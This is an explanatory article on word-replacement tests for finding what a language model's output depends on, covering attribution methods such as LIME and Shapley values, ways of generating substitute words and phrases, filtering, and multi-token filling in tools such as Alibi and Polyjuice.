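# Replacing Words in an Input to Test What a Language Model Depends On

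## What a word replacement test measures

A word replacement test is a method for finding out what a language model's output depends on. A tester takes a text that the model has processed, replaces some of its words, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. A large change suggests that the original words mattered to the output, at least compared with their replacements. The tester needs only to send the model text and read its output, with no access to its internals. In its overview of earlier work, *TRUE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explaining the reasoning of language models, lists perturbation (the general name for deliberate changes to an input) among the most widely used approaches that don't need such access.

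*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the reasoning behind the test to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. Under this method, if two situations differ in only one respect and an effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of the cause. It is hard to make two sentences differ in only one respect, because swapping one word for another can change the meaning, grammar and style all at once. Much of the research on word replacement is about choosing swaps that keep the comparison informative.

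### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read text as a series of tokens, which are often whole words but can be parts of words. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) shows a sentence in which "Himalayas" becomes the two tokens "Himal" and "ayas". Replacing "ayas" alone would usually leave a string that nobody would write, so it makes sense to work with spans. A span is one or more consecutive tokens that the tester replaces as a unit, and it can be as long as a sentence.

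A GPT-type model takes the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. A masked language model, such as BERT, takes a text with some tokens hidden and uses the words on both sides of each gap to assign probabilities to the tokens that could fill it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) associates the GPT type with writing tasks and the BERT type with tasks such as text classification.

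Either type can be the model tested for dependence on its input. Masked language models can also supply the replacement words, because they assign a probability to each word that could fill a gap. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) used BERT this way in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, with a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens.

### The four steps

The procedure is as follows.

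1. Choose a span in the original text.
2. Generate one or more substitutes, the pieces of text that will stand in the span's place. They may come from a word list, a rule or a second model. Amara and colleagues distinguish substitutes close in meaning to the original word from distant ones, and give the unfinished sentence "My sister went to the park and saw a", in which "school" or "basement" can take the place of "park".
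3. Insert a substitute and leave everything else as it was. The result is the perturbed text.
4. Run the tested model on both texts and compare the outputs.

For the comparison, the tester turns each output into a number, the score. The effect of the replacement is then

effect = score(original) − score(perturbed)

The score is often the probability that the model gives to one answer, such as its most probable answer on the original text. A probability is a better basis for comparison than the wording of a single reply. Amara and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different outputs with different random seeds. A tester who only read the replies could mistake this variation for an effect of the replacement.

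Suppose the prompt is "The trial drug was not harmful. Is it safe?" and the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.90. The tester replaces "not" first with "also" and then with "never". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Word in the position of "not" | Probability of "Yes" | Effect on the probability | Effect on the log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not (original) | 0.90 | | |
| also | 0.08 | 0.82 | 6.69 |
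| never | 0.93 | −0.03 | −0.56 |

Replacing "not" with "also" makes the sentence claim that the drug was harmful, and the probability of "Yes" falls sharply. With "never", the claim and the answer stay roughly the same. A tester who tried only "never" might wrongly conclude that the model ignores "not". The values 0.82 and −0.03 each measure the importance of "not" only relative to one replacement. An average over many replacements still depends on which ones are included and how much weight each receives.

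The last column uses another common score, the log-odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so a probability of 0.90 gives odds of 9, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Kim and colleagues measured effects on this scale, which stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. The choice of scale changes how effects compare. In the invented example, the effect of "also" is about 27 times the effect of "never" when measured in probability, but only about 12 times when measured in log-odds.

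The same thing happens with real models. Kim and colleagues took the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier rated as positive with probability 0.979, and replaced the comma after "clearly". The probability was 0.977 with "a" in its place and 0.457 with "not", so the comma has an effect of 0.002 or 0.522, depending on the substitute. With a padding marker, a filler token with no meaning, the probability was 0.890, which would make the comma look moderately important to the rating.

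The method started with fillers of this sort. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood that a network gave to the correct sentiment label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. In 2020, Kim and colleagues objected that a sentence with a blank in it is out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the texts the network learned from. They proposed testing how the model's output would change if other plausible tokens replaced the original token, rather than if it were absent. *LIME-LLM* (2026) continues this approach by using a large language model to fill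 the gaps with fluent text.

### Three questions for one procedure

People use the four steps to answer three questions: how much an output depends on a given span, what the smallest change to the text is that would alter the output, and whether an attribute mentioned in the text, such as a patient's gender, affects the output. Each question requires different substitutes and a different summary of the results, and answering one does not answer the others.

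An attribution score measures how much an output depends on a given span of the text. The simplest way to get a score for every span is leave-one-out scoring, which removes or replaces one span at a time, keeps the rest of the text unchanged, and takes the drop in the output's score as that span's importance. A text with M spans requires M + 1 runs of the model.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME removes random combinations of words from a text and runs the model on each of the many perturbed versions. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the texts closest to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its attribution score. The researchers acknowledge that if the tested model is strongly non-linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

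Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The Shapley value of a span is the average amount by which the score rises when the span joins a set of other spans, over all the sets it could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the classic formula, which for span i in a text of n spans is

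φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of spans that does not include i, |S| is the number of spans in the set, and v is the model's score when only the spans in the set are present.

The formula is easier to follow in a case where leave-one-out scoring fails. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, mentions medical notes with two warning signs, either of which is enough to trigger immediate triage. Let the score be 1 if the model orders immediate triage and 0 otherwise. Removing one sign leaves the other, so the score stays at 1 and leave-one-out scoring gives both signs an importance of zero. The Shapley value averages over two cases. Adding a sign to an empty note raises the score from 0 to 1, while adding it to a note that already contains the other sign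 leaves the score unchanged. Each case has a weight of ½, so each sign gets ½, and together they account for the whole score.

Exact Shapley values require the model's score on every subset of the spans. For 20 spans, that is more than a million perturbed texts, and *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes the exact calculation as infeasible for larger inputs. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style linear fit yields Shapley values if it gives the perturbed texts a particular set of weights, different from those LIME uses. They called this method Kernel SHAP, and the triage audit ran it with at most 512 combinations per input.

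Attribution scores can show that a model gives correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was correct on 94% of the test messages, but the scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

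Covert and colleagues showed that leave-one-out scoring, LIME and Shapley values belong to one family of 26 methods, which differ in how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. The calculations above address only the summary. Removal is a serious problem for text because there is no neutral way to remove a word. Deleting "not" from the drug example leaves "The trial drug was harmful", which reverses the claim instead of just removing information from it. A Shapley value built on such deletions has this problem in every one of its terms.

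Someone who wants the smallest change that would alter an output is looking for a particular perturbed text and may not need a score for every span. In the drug example, swapping "not" for "also" is enough. In 2016, Li and colleagues framed this problem as finding the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. Trying every combination takes too long for all but short texts, so they trained a second network to choose the words. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of words removed if the label changed, and 0 otherwise. The result can look different from a list of attribution scores. In the triage note, each warning sign has a Shapley value of ½, but changing only one doesn't affect the output, and the smallest change that cancels the order for immediate triage involves both.

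Newer versions of the search look for changes that could occur in a real text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model answered a medical question, made the smallest realistic change to the case that should lead to a different, intended answer, and then answered the rewritten question. One case involved calculating the loading dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, for a 50 kg patient, with a distribution volume of 60 mL per kilogram and a target concentration of 0.5 units per mL. The model changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, and the change succeeded because the model then gave the intended answer. In another case, the model changed a 24-year-old man to a woman of the same age. An automated judge gave this change full marks for plausibility, but it failed the test because the model's answer stayed the same.

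To find out whether gender matters to a model's medical answers in general, the tester has to change every mention of it at once and repeat this over many texts, because a single case can't settle the question. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models with physicians on triage, used a language model to swap pronouns, nouns such as "mother" and "husband", phrases such as "52-year-old male", and shorthand such as "28F", used on the forum Reddit. The model was instructed to keep all other medical content exactly as written. The question determines the substitutes in this test, so the tester can't choose a word because it is likely or because it does the most damage.

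Researchers often summarize such experiments with the flip rate, the share of texts on which the model's answer changes. This measure is coarse because it misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. But paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed the answer on 14.1%.

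## Generating substitutes for a single word

Unlike the gender test, most tests allow thousands of possible substitutes for a word, so the tester needs a candidate generator, a source that proposes some of them. Several generators come from research on lexical substitution, the task of replacing a word in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. Researchers test methods for this task on sentences for which people have suggested replacements. The SemEval 2007 collection has 2,010 such sentences, ten for each of 201 words, and CoInCo has about 15,000 examples.

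Sometimes a tester wants a substitute that changes the meaning. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022) note in *Always Keep your Target in Mind* that the best type of substitute depends on the task. In their example, "My daughter purchased a new car", "car" could become "automobile" (a synonym), "bike" (a different vehicle) or "motor vehicle" (a broader category).

### Choosing the kind of substitute

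Suppose a classifier rates "The movie was great" as positive. Replacing "great" with a near-synonym such as "terrific" tests sensitivity to wording. The rating should barely change, and a large change suggests that the classifier responds to the particular word rather than its meaning. Replacing "great" with an opposite such as "terrible" tests whether the classifier uses the meaning at all, so the rating should change. Typical words are those that often follow "The movie was", such as "good", "long", "bad" and "over". Replacing "great" with these tests how much the rating depends on having "great" instead of a word that usually appears there.

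An effect of the same size can therefore be a fault in one test and correct behaviour in another. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a sentiment classifier with a scathing review that began "'enigma' is a good name for a movie". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier mislabel the review, although the meaning had hardly changed. But if "bad" replaces "good" in "this was a good movie", they expect the label to change, because the sentiment changes too.

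### Word lists, dictionaries and embeddings

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) classifies replacement words by source: any token at all, imitations of typing errors, lookalike characters, synonym lists, neighbours in an embedding space, and the predictions of a language model. Typing errors and lookalike characters are less useful for measuring how much a model depends on a word, because they test whether the model can still recognize the word.

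The simplest generator draws tokens at random from a vocabulary. It needs no second model and doesn't favor any kind of word, but most of its substitutes don't fit the sentence. A vocabulary like BERT's contains numbers, punctuation marks and fragments of words, so "The movie was great" may become "The movie was seventeen" or "The movie was ;". If the model's output changes, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the loss of "great" or the broken sentence.

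Drawing only words of the same part of speech removes many of these failures. If a program labels the original word as an adjective, for example, the tester picks a substitute from a list of adjectives. This can produce a sensible sentence like "The movie was wooden", but also "The movie was pregnant". Verbs are harder because they differ in the objects they can take. Replacing "read" with "slept" in "She read the book" gives the ungrammatical "She slept the book".

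A synonym dictionary lists words that can share a given word's meaning. The usual choice for English is WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. The main weakness of a simple lookup is that it doesn't determine which of a word's senses the sentence uses. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, looked for substitutes for "strong" in a sentence about a wine that is "too strong to drink". WordNet gave "hard", "solid", "stiff" and "firm", which describe a strong table better than a strong wine.

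Dictionaries also miss good substitutes. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues counted how often a generator's list contained at least one word that human annotators had suggested. On SemEval 2007, WordNet's list contained one in 64.7% of cases, while the top 50 candidates from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, contained one in 91.2%.

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, so a generator can use a word's nearest neighbours as substitutes. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. Roth and colleagues list "fast" and "slow" as words that end up close together, along with related words such as "English", "American" and "Australian". A correction called counter-fitting moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of merely related words apart. It doesn't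 separate a word's different senses, because each word still has only one embedding for all its uses.

### Predictions from a masked language model

A masked language model predicts the hidden word from its context, so it can avoid substitutes that don't fit, such as "stiff" or "solid" to describe a wine. It also rarely suggests unusual words.

Masking a word also hides its meaning from the model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The movie was great". Once "great" is masked, nothing in the sentence indicates whether the film was good or bad, and the model may give a high probability to either word. In the wine example, Zhou and colleagues got "hot", "thick", "sweet" and "much" from BERT. Such substitutes are a problem if the tester wants near-synonyms, but "bad"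 is a suitable candidate if the aim is to learn what "great" adds to its context. Some methods average the output over many such predictions.

Leaving the word visible causes the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues report that BERT then puts about 99.99% of the probability on the original word, so the ranking of all other words depends on the remaining 0.01%. The candidates for "strong" became "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much", and the first two are other forms of "strong".

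Their remedy was to leave the word in place and weaken its embedding by dropout, which sets a random share of the embedding's numbers to zero (about three in ten at a dropout rate of 0.3). BERT then has only partial information about the original word and must rely on the context for the rest. For the wine, this produced "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard", of which "powerful" and "potent" are good substitutes.

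Zhou and colleagues score a candidate w′ for the original word w as

score(w′) = log [ P(w′) / (1 − P(w)) ]

where both probabilities come from BERT after the dropout. Suppose the original word still gets a probability of 0.90 and "powerful" gets 0.04. The fraction is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, so "powerful" has 40% of the probability that is left once the original word is set aside. The denominator is the same for every candidate in a given position, so it doesn't affect their order. It matters when the tester compares candidates for different words in the sentence.

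Mattern and colleagues used this fraction, without the logarithm, to test whether a text had been part of a model's training data. They generated 100 variants of the text, each with one word replaced, and compared how well the model predicted the original and the variants. A model that predicts the original much better was probably trained on it. The comparison is fair only if the variants are about as plausible as the original and mean the same thing, so replacing "great" with "bad" would make it unfair. Mattern and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.7. Zhou and colleagues had found a benefit only between about 0.1 and 0.4, although they used a larger version of BERT and a different measure of success.

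The evidence for dropout is mixed. On SemEval 2007, Zhou and colleagues' top 50 candidates included a human suggestion in 79.5% of cases with the word masked, 90.3% with it visible and 94.2% with dropout. Their full system also checks how much each candidate changes BERT's representation of the sentence, and its first choice matched a human suggestion 51.1% of the time. Removing the check lowered this to 13.1%, while removing dropout lowered it only to 48.6%, so most of the improvement came from the check.

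Two other groups could not reproduce the results, and neither had access to the original code. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) rebuilt the method in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, and its first choice was right only 16.7% of the time. Arefyev and colleagues got 38.3% from BERT with the word visible and no dropout, compared with the 9.2% Zhou and colleagues had reported. Arefyev and colleagues had removed other forms of the original word from the list and converted the rest to their dictionary forms, which may explain part of the gap.

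Arefyev and colleagues also took the original word into account, by multiplying two probabilities, one for how well a candidate fits the context and one for how close its embedding is to that of the original word. With XLNet, another language model that can fill gaps, this raised the share of correct first choices on SemEval 2007 from 31.7% to 49.5%. The method failed on one sentence containing the ambiguous word "can", where it returned "will", "could" and "cannot". These fit the most common sense of "can" but not its sense in the sentence, which XLNet had found without the extra step.

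Vladika and colleagues gave the model the original sentence followed by a copy with the word masked, so the model could see the word while predicting substitutes for it. Arefyev and colleagues had already found that repeating the sentence works well with this type of model. In a survey of 21 people, all close colleagues of the researchers, 62% of answers favoured the new method's single-word substitutes, compared with 45% for dropout and 25% for the benchmark's own answers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because two methods could propose the same word. When respondents could not see the original word, they favoured the three almost equally. The new method's raw candidates still included opposites, which the researchers removed using WordNet.

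### Ranking candidates by gradient

Unlike all the generators above, gradient ranking uses the tested model to estimate which tokens would change the model's output most. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used on models that a tester can only reach by sending text.

The tester first chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to a particular answer. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a token's embedding increases. If e_old is the embedding of the original token and e_new that of a candidate, the estimated effect of the swap is

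change in L ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *HotFlip* introduced this estimate in slightly different notation, mainly for swapping single characters. It represents each token as a one-hot vector x, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token a for token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimate is ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. The two formulas agree because multiplying a one-hot vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding version to choose token swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of it.

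Estimating the effects of replacements is much faster than testing each one. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, testing every single-token replacement takes about 600,000 runs of the model. Estimating all their effects takes one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same shortcut to find which tokens in a response earned it a high score from a reward model (a model that grades responses). It uses one fixed replacement for every token, and a single backward pass instead of one run per token.

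The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured at the original token. That is reasonable for a tiny change to the embedding, but there are no words between "great" and "good", so a replacement can't be made in small steps. To see how the estimate can fail, suppose each embedding is a single number e and the loss is 1 + 0.4e − 0.1e². The original token is at 0, where the slope is 0.4.

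| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The estimate ranks C first, although C lowers the loss. A and B have the same real effect, but B's estimate is three times as large. Replacing several words at once adds another source of error, because each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but that gradient-based searches usually succeed anyway.

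The usual solution is to shortlist candidates with the gradient and then run the model on them. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) does this to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model Gemma 2 2B. It draws from the 512 tokens with the best gradient estimates and measures the real effect of each one drawn. It uses the gradient in only about half of its replacement rounds, and in the others it samples from the model's own predictions.

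Even a perfect gradient ranking would suit only some tests. It selects the replacement words with the largest effect on the loss, so it is useful for finding a change that alters an answer. It would be a misleading measure of a word's ordinary importance, because almost any word looks important when it is replaced with the most damaging word in a vocabulary of 30,000.

### Filtering the candidates

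Every generator produces some unsuitable candidates, which testers remove with filters. A grammar filter checks whether the new sentence is well formed. A part-of-speech filter checks that the new word is the same part of speech as the old one. Filters for similarity of meaning commonly use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A fluency filter uses a language model to calculate the sentence's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each word given the words before it.

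The table below applies these filters to five candidate substitutes for "great" in "The movie was great". The verdicts are a reader's judgement, not a program's output.

| Candidate | Grammar | Part of speech | Similar meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| bad | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| large | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| greatly | fail | fail | pass | fail |
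| cancelled | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only "terrific" passes every filter, so it is the right choice for testing sensitivity to wording. To find an opposite, the tester has to reverse the meaning filter, which leaves only "bad". To find typical words, the tester should drop the meaning filter. "Terrific" and "bad" then both qualify, as does "cancelled" if the tester accepts a different part of speech.

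In practice the filters are less reliable than this. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied *HotFlip* to whole words, they required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common function words and other forms of the original word. One replacement that passed turned "culkin exudes none of the charm" into "culkin infuses none of the charm", which a reviewer wouldn't write. Under these rules, one or two replacements changed the classifier's label in only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This could be because the classifier was fairly robust, or because the filters left few words to try.

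Comparing whole sentences can catch changes that comparing single words misses. This check accounted for most of the performance of Zhou and colleagues' system. It compares BERT's representation of each token before and after the replacement, and gives more weight to the tokens most closely connected to the replaced word. In the wine sentence, the similarity was 0.86 for "hot", 0.92 for "tough" and 0.93 for "powerful". The order is sensible, but "tough" and "powerful" are so close that a fixed threshold would probably keep both or reject both.

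A fluency filter that rejects every substitute that raises perplexity would discard many words that people consider suitable. Vladika and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that the annotators' suggestions raised the average from 229 to 292 on SemEval 2007, though they lowered it from 258 to 232 on CoInCo.

### Masked models and large language models

A tester can generate substitutes by prompting a large language model. The prompt can specify the kind of word wanted, such as adjectives with the opposite meaning, which is hard to do with a mask.

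*Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (Liu and Henao, 2025) compared how well the two types of model suggest words to improve a sentence. It judged the results with BARTScore, which measures the probability that the language model BART assigns to the new sentence given the original. The first column of figures below shows the new sentence's score divided by the original's, averaged over four datasets (higher is better). The second shows how often a generator's first choice scored best among its top three, for words that both a human annotator and a model had changed in the same way.

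| Generator | Average score ratio | First choice was best of three |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, without extra training | 0.83 | 65% |
| Thesaurus rules | 0.85 | 60% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 76% |
| BERT trained to match BARTScore | 0.86 | 96% |

The large language models were better at putting their best candidate first, but the score ratios are too close to show a clear advantage. The ratios vary by about 0.02 to 0.04 between datasets, and LLaMA's is slightly below the untrained BERT's. The trained BERT had an advantage because it was trained on the same score used to evaluate it. It stayed ahead on a second automatic score, but the two scores have a correlation of more than 0.9, so the second is not much of an independent check. The human judgements are also weak evidence. Five annotators saw candidates from the trained BERT, and their agreement on whether to use one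 was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both large language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The comparison also rewards good writing, and a generator that improves a sentence isn't necessarily the best one for testing what another model depends on. For that purpose, what a generator returns may matter more than its score. A masked model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which a tester can use to weight the candidates in an average, while the prompted models in this comparison typically returned three words.

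### Words that split into several tokens

A masked model fills each mask with one token. If the tester covers a whole word such as "Himalayas" with one mask, the substitute must be a single token, which excludes much of the language. Arefyev and colleagues note that BERT and XLNet have vocabularies of about 30,000 word pieces, compared with 180,000 and 800,000 whole words for two older models in their study. The missing words tend to be rare or technical. In a medical prompt, the natural alternatives to a drug's name are other drug names, and a masked model may be unable to suggest any of them with one token.

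The model can also make the opposite error and fill the gap with only a piece of a word. Vladika and colleagues chose RoBERTa partly because they regarded its tokens as full words, but their method still sometimes produced incomplete words. They also found benchmark answers that no single prediction could match, such as "very much" for "enough". Gradient ranking has a similar limit because the basic estimate swaps one token for another, so it can't replace a one-token word with a three-token word.

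*DHPLT* (2026), a collection of texts in many languages for studying how words change meaning, uses masked models to find the 15 most likely substitutes for each occurrence of a word. For one of these models, XLM-R, it avoids troublesome words by covering only target words that are also in the vocabulary of a second model. T5, a model trained to fill gaps of varying length, was unsuitable because it tended to produce longer sequences instead of single words.

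## Generating substitutes for phrases and sentences

When a substitute has more than one token, the tokens have to fit each other as well as the surrounding text. In "She flew to New York on Monday", the city's name takes up two tokens. A generator that chooses each new token separately can return two that are each likely in their position but never appear together.

### Filling several positions

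Suppose a tester hides both tokens of the name, and the only plausible fillings are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. A perfectly accurate masked language model assigns 0.5 each to "New" and "Los" in the first position, and to "York" and "Angeles" in the second.

Parallel filling draws both tokens from these probabilities after a single run of the model. The draws are independent, so the probability of getting token a followed by token b is

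P(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Autoregressive filling draws the first token, puts it in the text and runs the model again before drawing the second:

P(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a)

Once "New" is in place, the probability of "York" rises from 0.5 to 1, and that of "Angeles" falls to 0.

| Filling | Parallel | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New Angeles | 0.25 | 0 |
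| Los York | 0.25 | 0 |

Parallel filling produces the name of a city that doesn't exist half the time. When it does, a change in the tested model's output is as hard to interpret as one caused by a random token.

A more accurate masked model wouldn't help, because every single-position probability in the example is already exact. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about diffusion language models, which write text by filling many hidden positions at a time. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives an example in which "New York" and "Mexico City" could be mixed into "New City". It also derives a minimum error for parallel filling, which depends on how closely the tokens are linked and applies even to an ideal model.

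Taking the most likely token in each position can also mix parts of different phrases. If "New York" and "New Orleans" each have a probability of 0.3 and "Los Angeles" has 0.4, the most likely first token is "New" (0.6) and the most likely second token is "Angeles" (0.4), which gives "New Angeles". In *Rethinking Soft Tokens*, a prompt offering a choice between Harry Potter and Star Wars made "Harry Wars" the most likely result.

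The drawback of autoregressive filling is that a gap of five tokens takes five runs instead of one. *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) treats filling one token per run as exact but very slow, and attributes the well-known loss of accuracy in parallel filling to drawing the tokens independently. *CreditDecoding* (2025) describes a common compromise of filling only the positions where the top token's probability exceeds a threshold and leaving the others hidden for the next round. With a threshold of 0.9, neither position in the first example would qualify at the start, but once one token was in place, the other would.

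The same difficulty arises between words that are far apart. LIME and Shapley values require texts with several spans replaced at once. If "Paris" and "French" are both hidden in a paragraph, filling the gaps in parallel may put "Rome" in one and "German" in the other.

### The Alibi sampler

Alibi, a Python library from the company Seldon for explaining the outputs of machine learning models, implements both methods. Its sampler takes a text and a masked language model and returns as many perturbed texts as the user requests. Seldon's reference page, *alibi.explainers.anchors.language_model_text_sampler*, lists the main settings.

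The user gives the positions of the words to keep. Alibi calls this set an anchor because the method that uses the sampler looks for words that are enough to keep a model's answer the same. The sampler also keeps punctuation and any other words the user lists. It masks each remaining word with a probability of 0.5 by default, and it always masks at least one.

The masked model then ranks the tokens for each gap, and the sampler keeps the 100 most likely (the top-n cut-off), leaving out punctuation and word fragments. A word made of several tokens gets a single mask.

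Parallel filling is the default. To save time, the sampler in this mode creates one masking pattern for every ten perturbed texts and fills each pattern ten times. In autoregressive mode, it creates a new pattern for every text and fills the gaps from left to right, running the model again after each word. A comment in Seldon's source code describes this mode as considerably slow.

Another default, at least as important, is that the code draws evenly from the 100 candidates unless the user turns on a separate option. The documentation instead describes the words as drawn according to the model's predictions. With even draws, the most likely word and the hundredth each have a 1% chance, which removes most of the benefit of autoregressive filling. After choosing "New", the sampler has a much better shortlist for the next position, but "York" still has only a 1% chance. To get the probabilities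 in the table above, a tester has to change both settings, and also raise the cut-off if likely words fall outside the top 100.

### Infilling with T5 and BART

Alibi fills each mask with one token, so a replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original phrase. It can't replace "New York" with "Chicago" or "Salt Lake City". Infilling models can, because they can fill a single mask with a span of any length.

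BART learned to do this during training. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced spans of text with a single mask each and trained the model to reconstruct the original. Span lengths came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, so about 5% of the masks stood for no tokens. The model therefore had to learn how many tokens were missing as well as which ones. BART also avoids the "New Angeles" problem, because it uses the text on both sides of a gap but writes its output from left to right, with each new token depending on those before it.

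*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, a Google model trained on a similar exercise. Each missing span has a different mask, and the model's output consists of the missing pieces. A program can insert these into the original without changing anything else. BART writes out the whole text again, so its output needs to be checked for changes to the parts that should stay the same.

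Substitutes that can differ in length from the original text suit searches for small changes that alter a model's answer. CELL, one such search method, gets its substitutes from an infilling model. Varying length is a disadvantage in tests that trace a word's effect through a model's layers, because these tests usually need the original and the substitute to have the same number of tokens.

Hiding a phrase removes more information than hiding a word, so an infilling model may change the subject. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) used T5 to replace "for kids" in "It is great for kids". One of its fillings was "to meet you". The new sentence is fluent, but it is a greeting instead of a recommendation, so comparing the two would reveal little about how much a review's rating depends on "for kids".

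### Controlled rewriting with Polyjuice

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice to generate substitutes based on the original sentence. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Polyjuice's input contains the original sentence, a control code naming the kind of change, and optionally a copy of the sentence with blanks where the change should go. If the user gives only the sentence, Polyjuice chooses the code and the blanks.

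There are eight codes. In "A dog is embraced by the woman", the negation code adds "not", the quantifier code changes "A dog is" to "Three dogs are", the lexical code changes "embraced" to "attacked", and the insert code adds "little" before "woman". The other four delete a phrase, replace a phrase, swap parts of the sentence, or change its grammatical structure. A tool that replaced only "A dog" with "Three dogs" would leave "is" unchanged.

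The codes are useful because likely fillings often aren't the ones a tester needs. Models without codes suggested "also" and "fun and" for a blank before "great" in "It is great for kids", while the negation code is meant to produce "not". Wu and colleagues report that codes raised the success rate for the requested kind of change by as much as 42%.

They also compared four generators on 300 sentences. Self-BLEU measures how much a generator's outputs overlap with each other, so a lower figure means more variety. The second column measures how much the new sentence's grammatical structure differs from the original's.

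| Generator | Self-BLEU | Structural distance |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, replacing single tokens | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| T5 | 0.12 | 3.50 |
| GPT-2 without the extra training | 0.18 | 6.35 |

Polyjuice's outputs are more varied than RoBERTa's single-token replacements but less varied than T5's outputs, and they are closer to the original than T5's but not as close as RoBERTa's. Variety isn't valuable in itself, and some of T5's comes from text that is off topic.

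Replacing phrases can reveal effects on a model's prediction that attribution scores don't show. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier was 98.2% confident that "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" duplicated another question about helping a depressed friend. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking words, gave "friend" a low score and "in depression" a high one. Yet changing "friend" to "woman" reversed the prediction, while changing "in depression" to "suicidal" left it the same. Wu and colleagues looked for surprising cases, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

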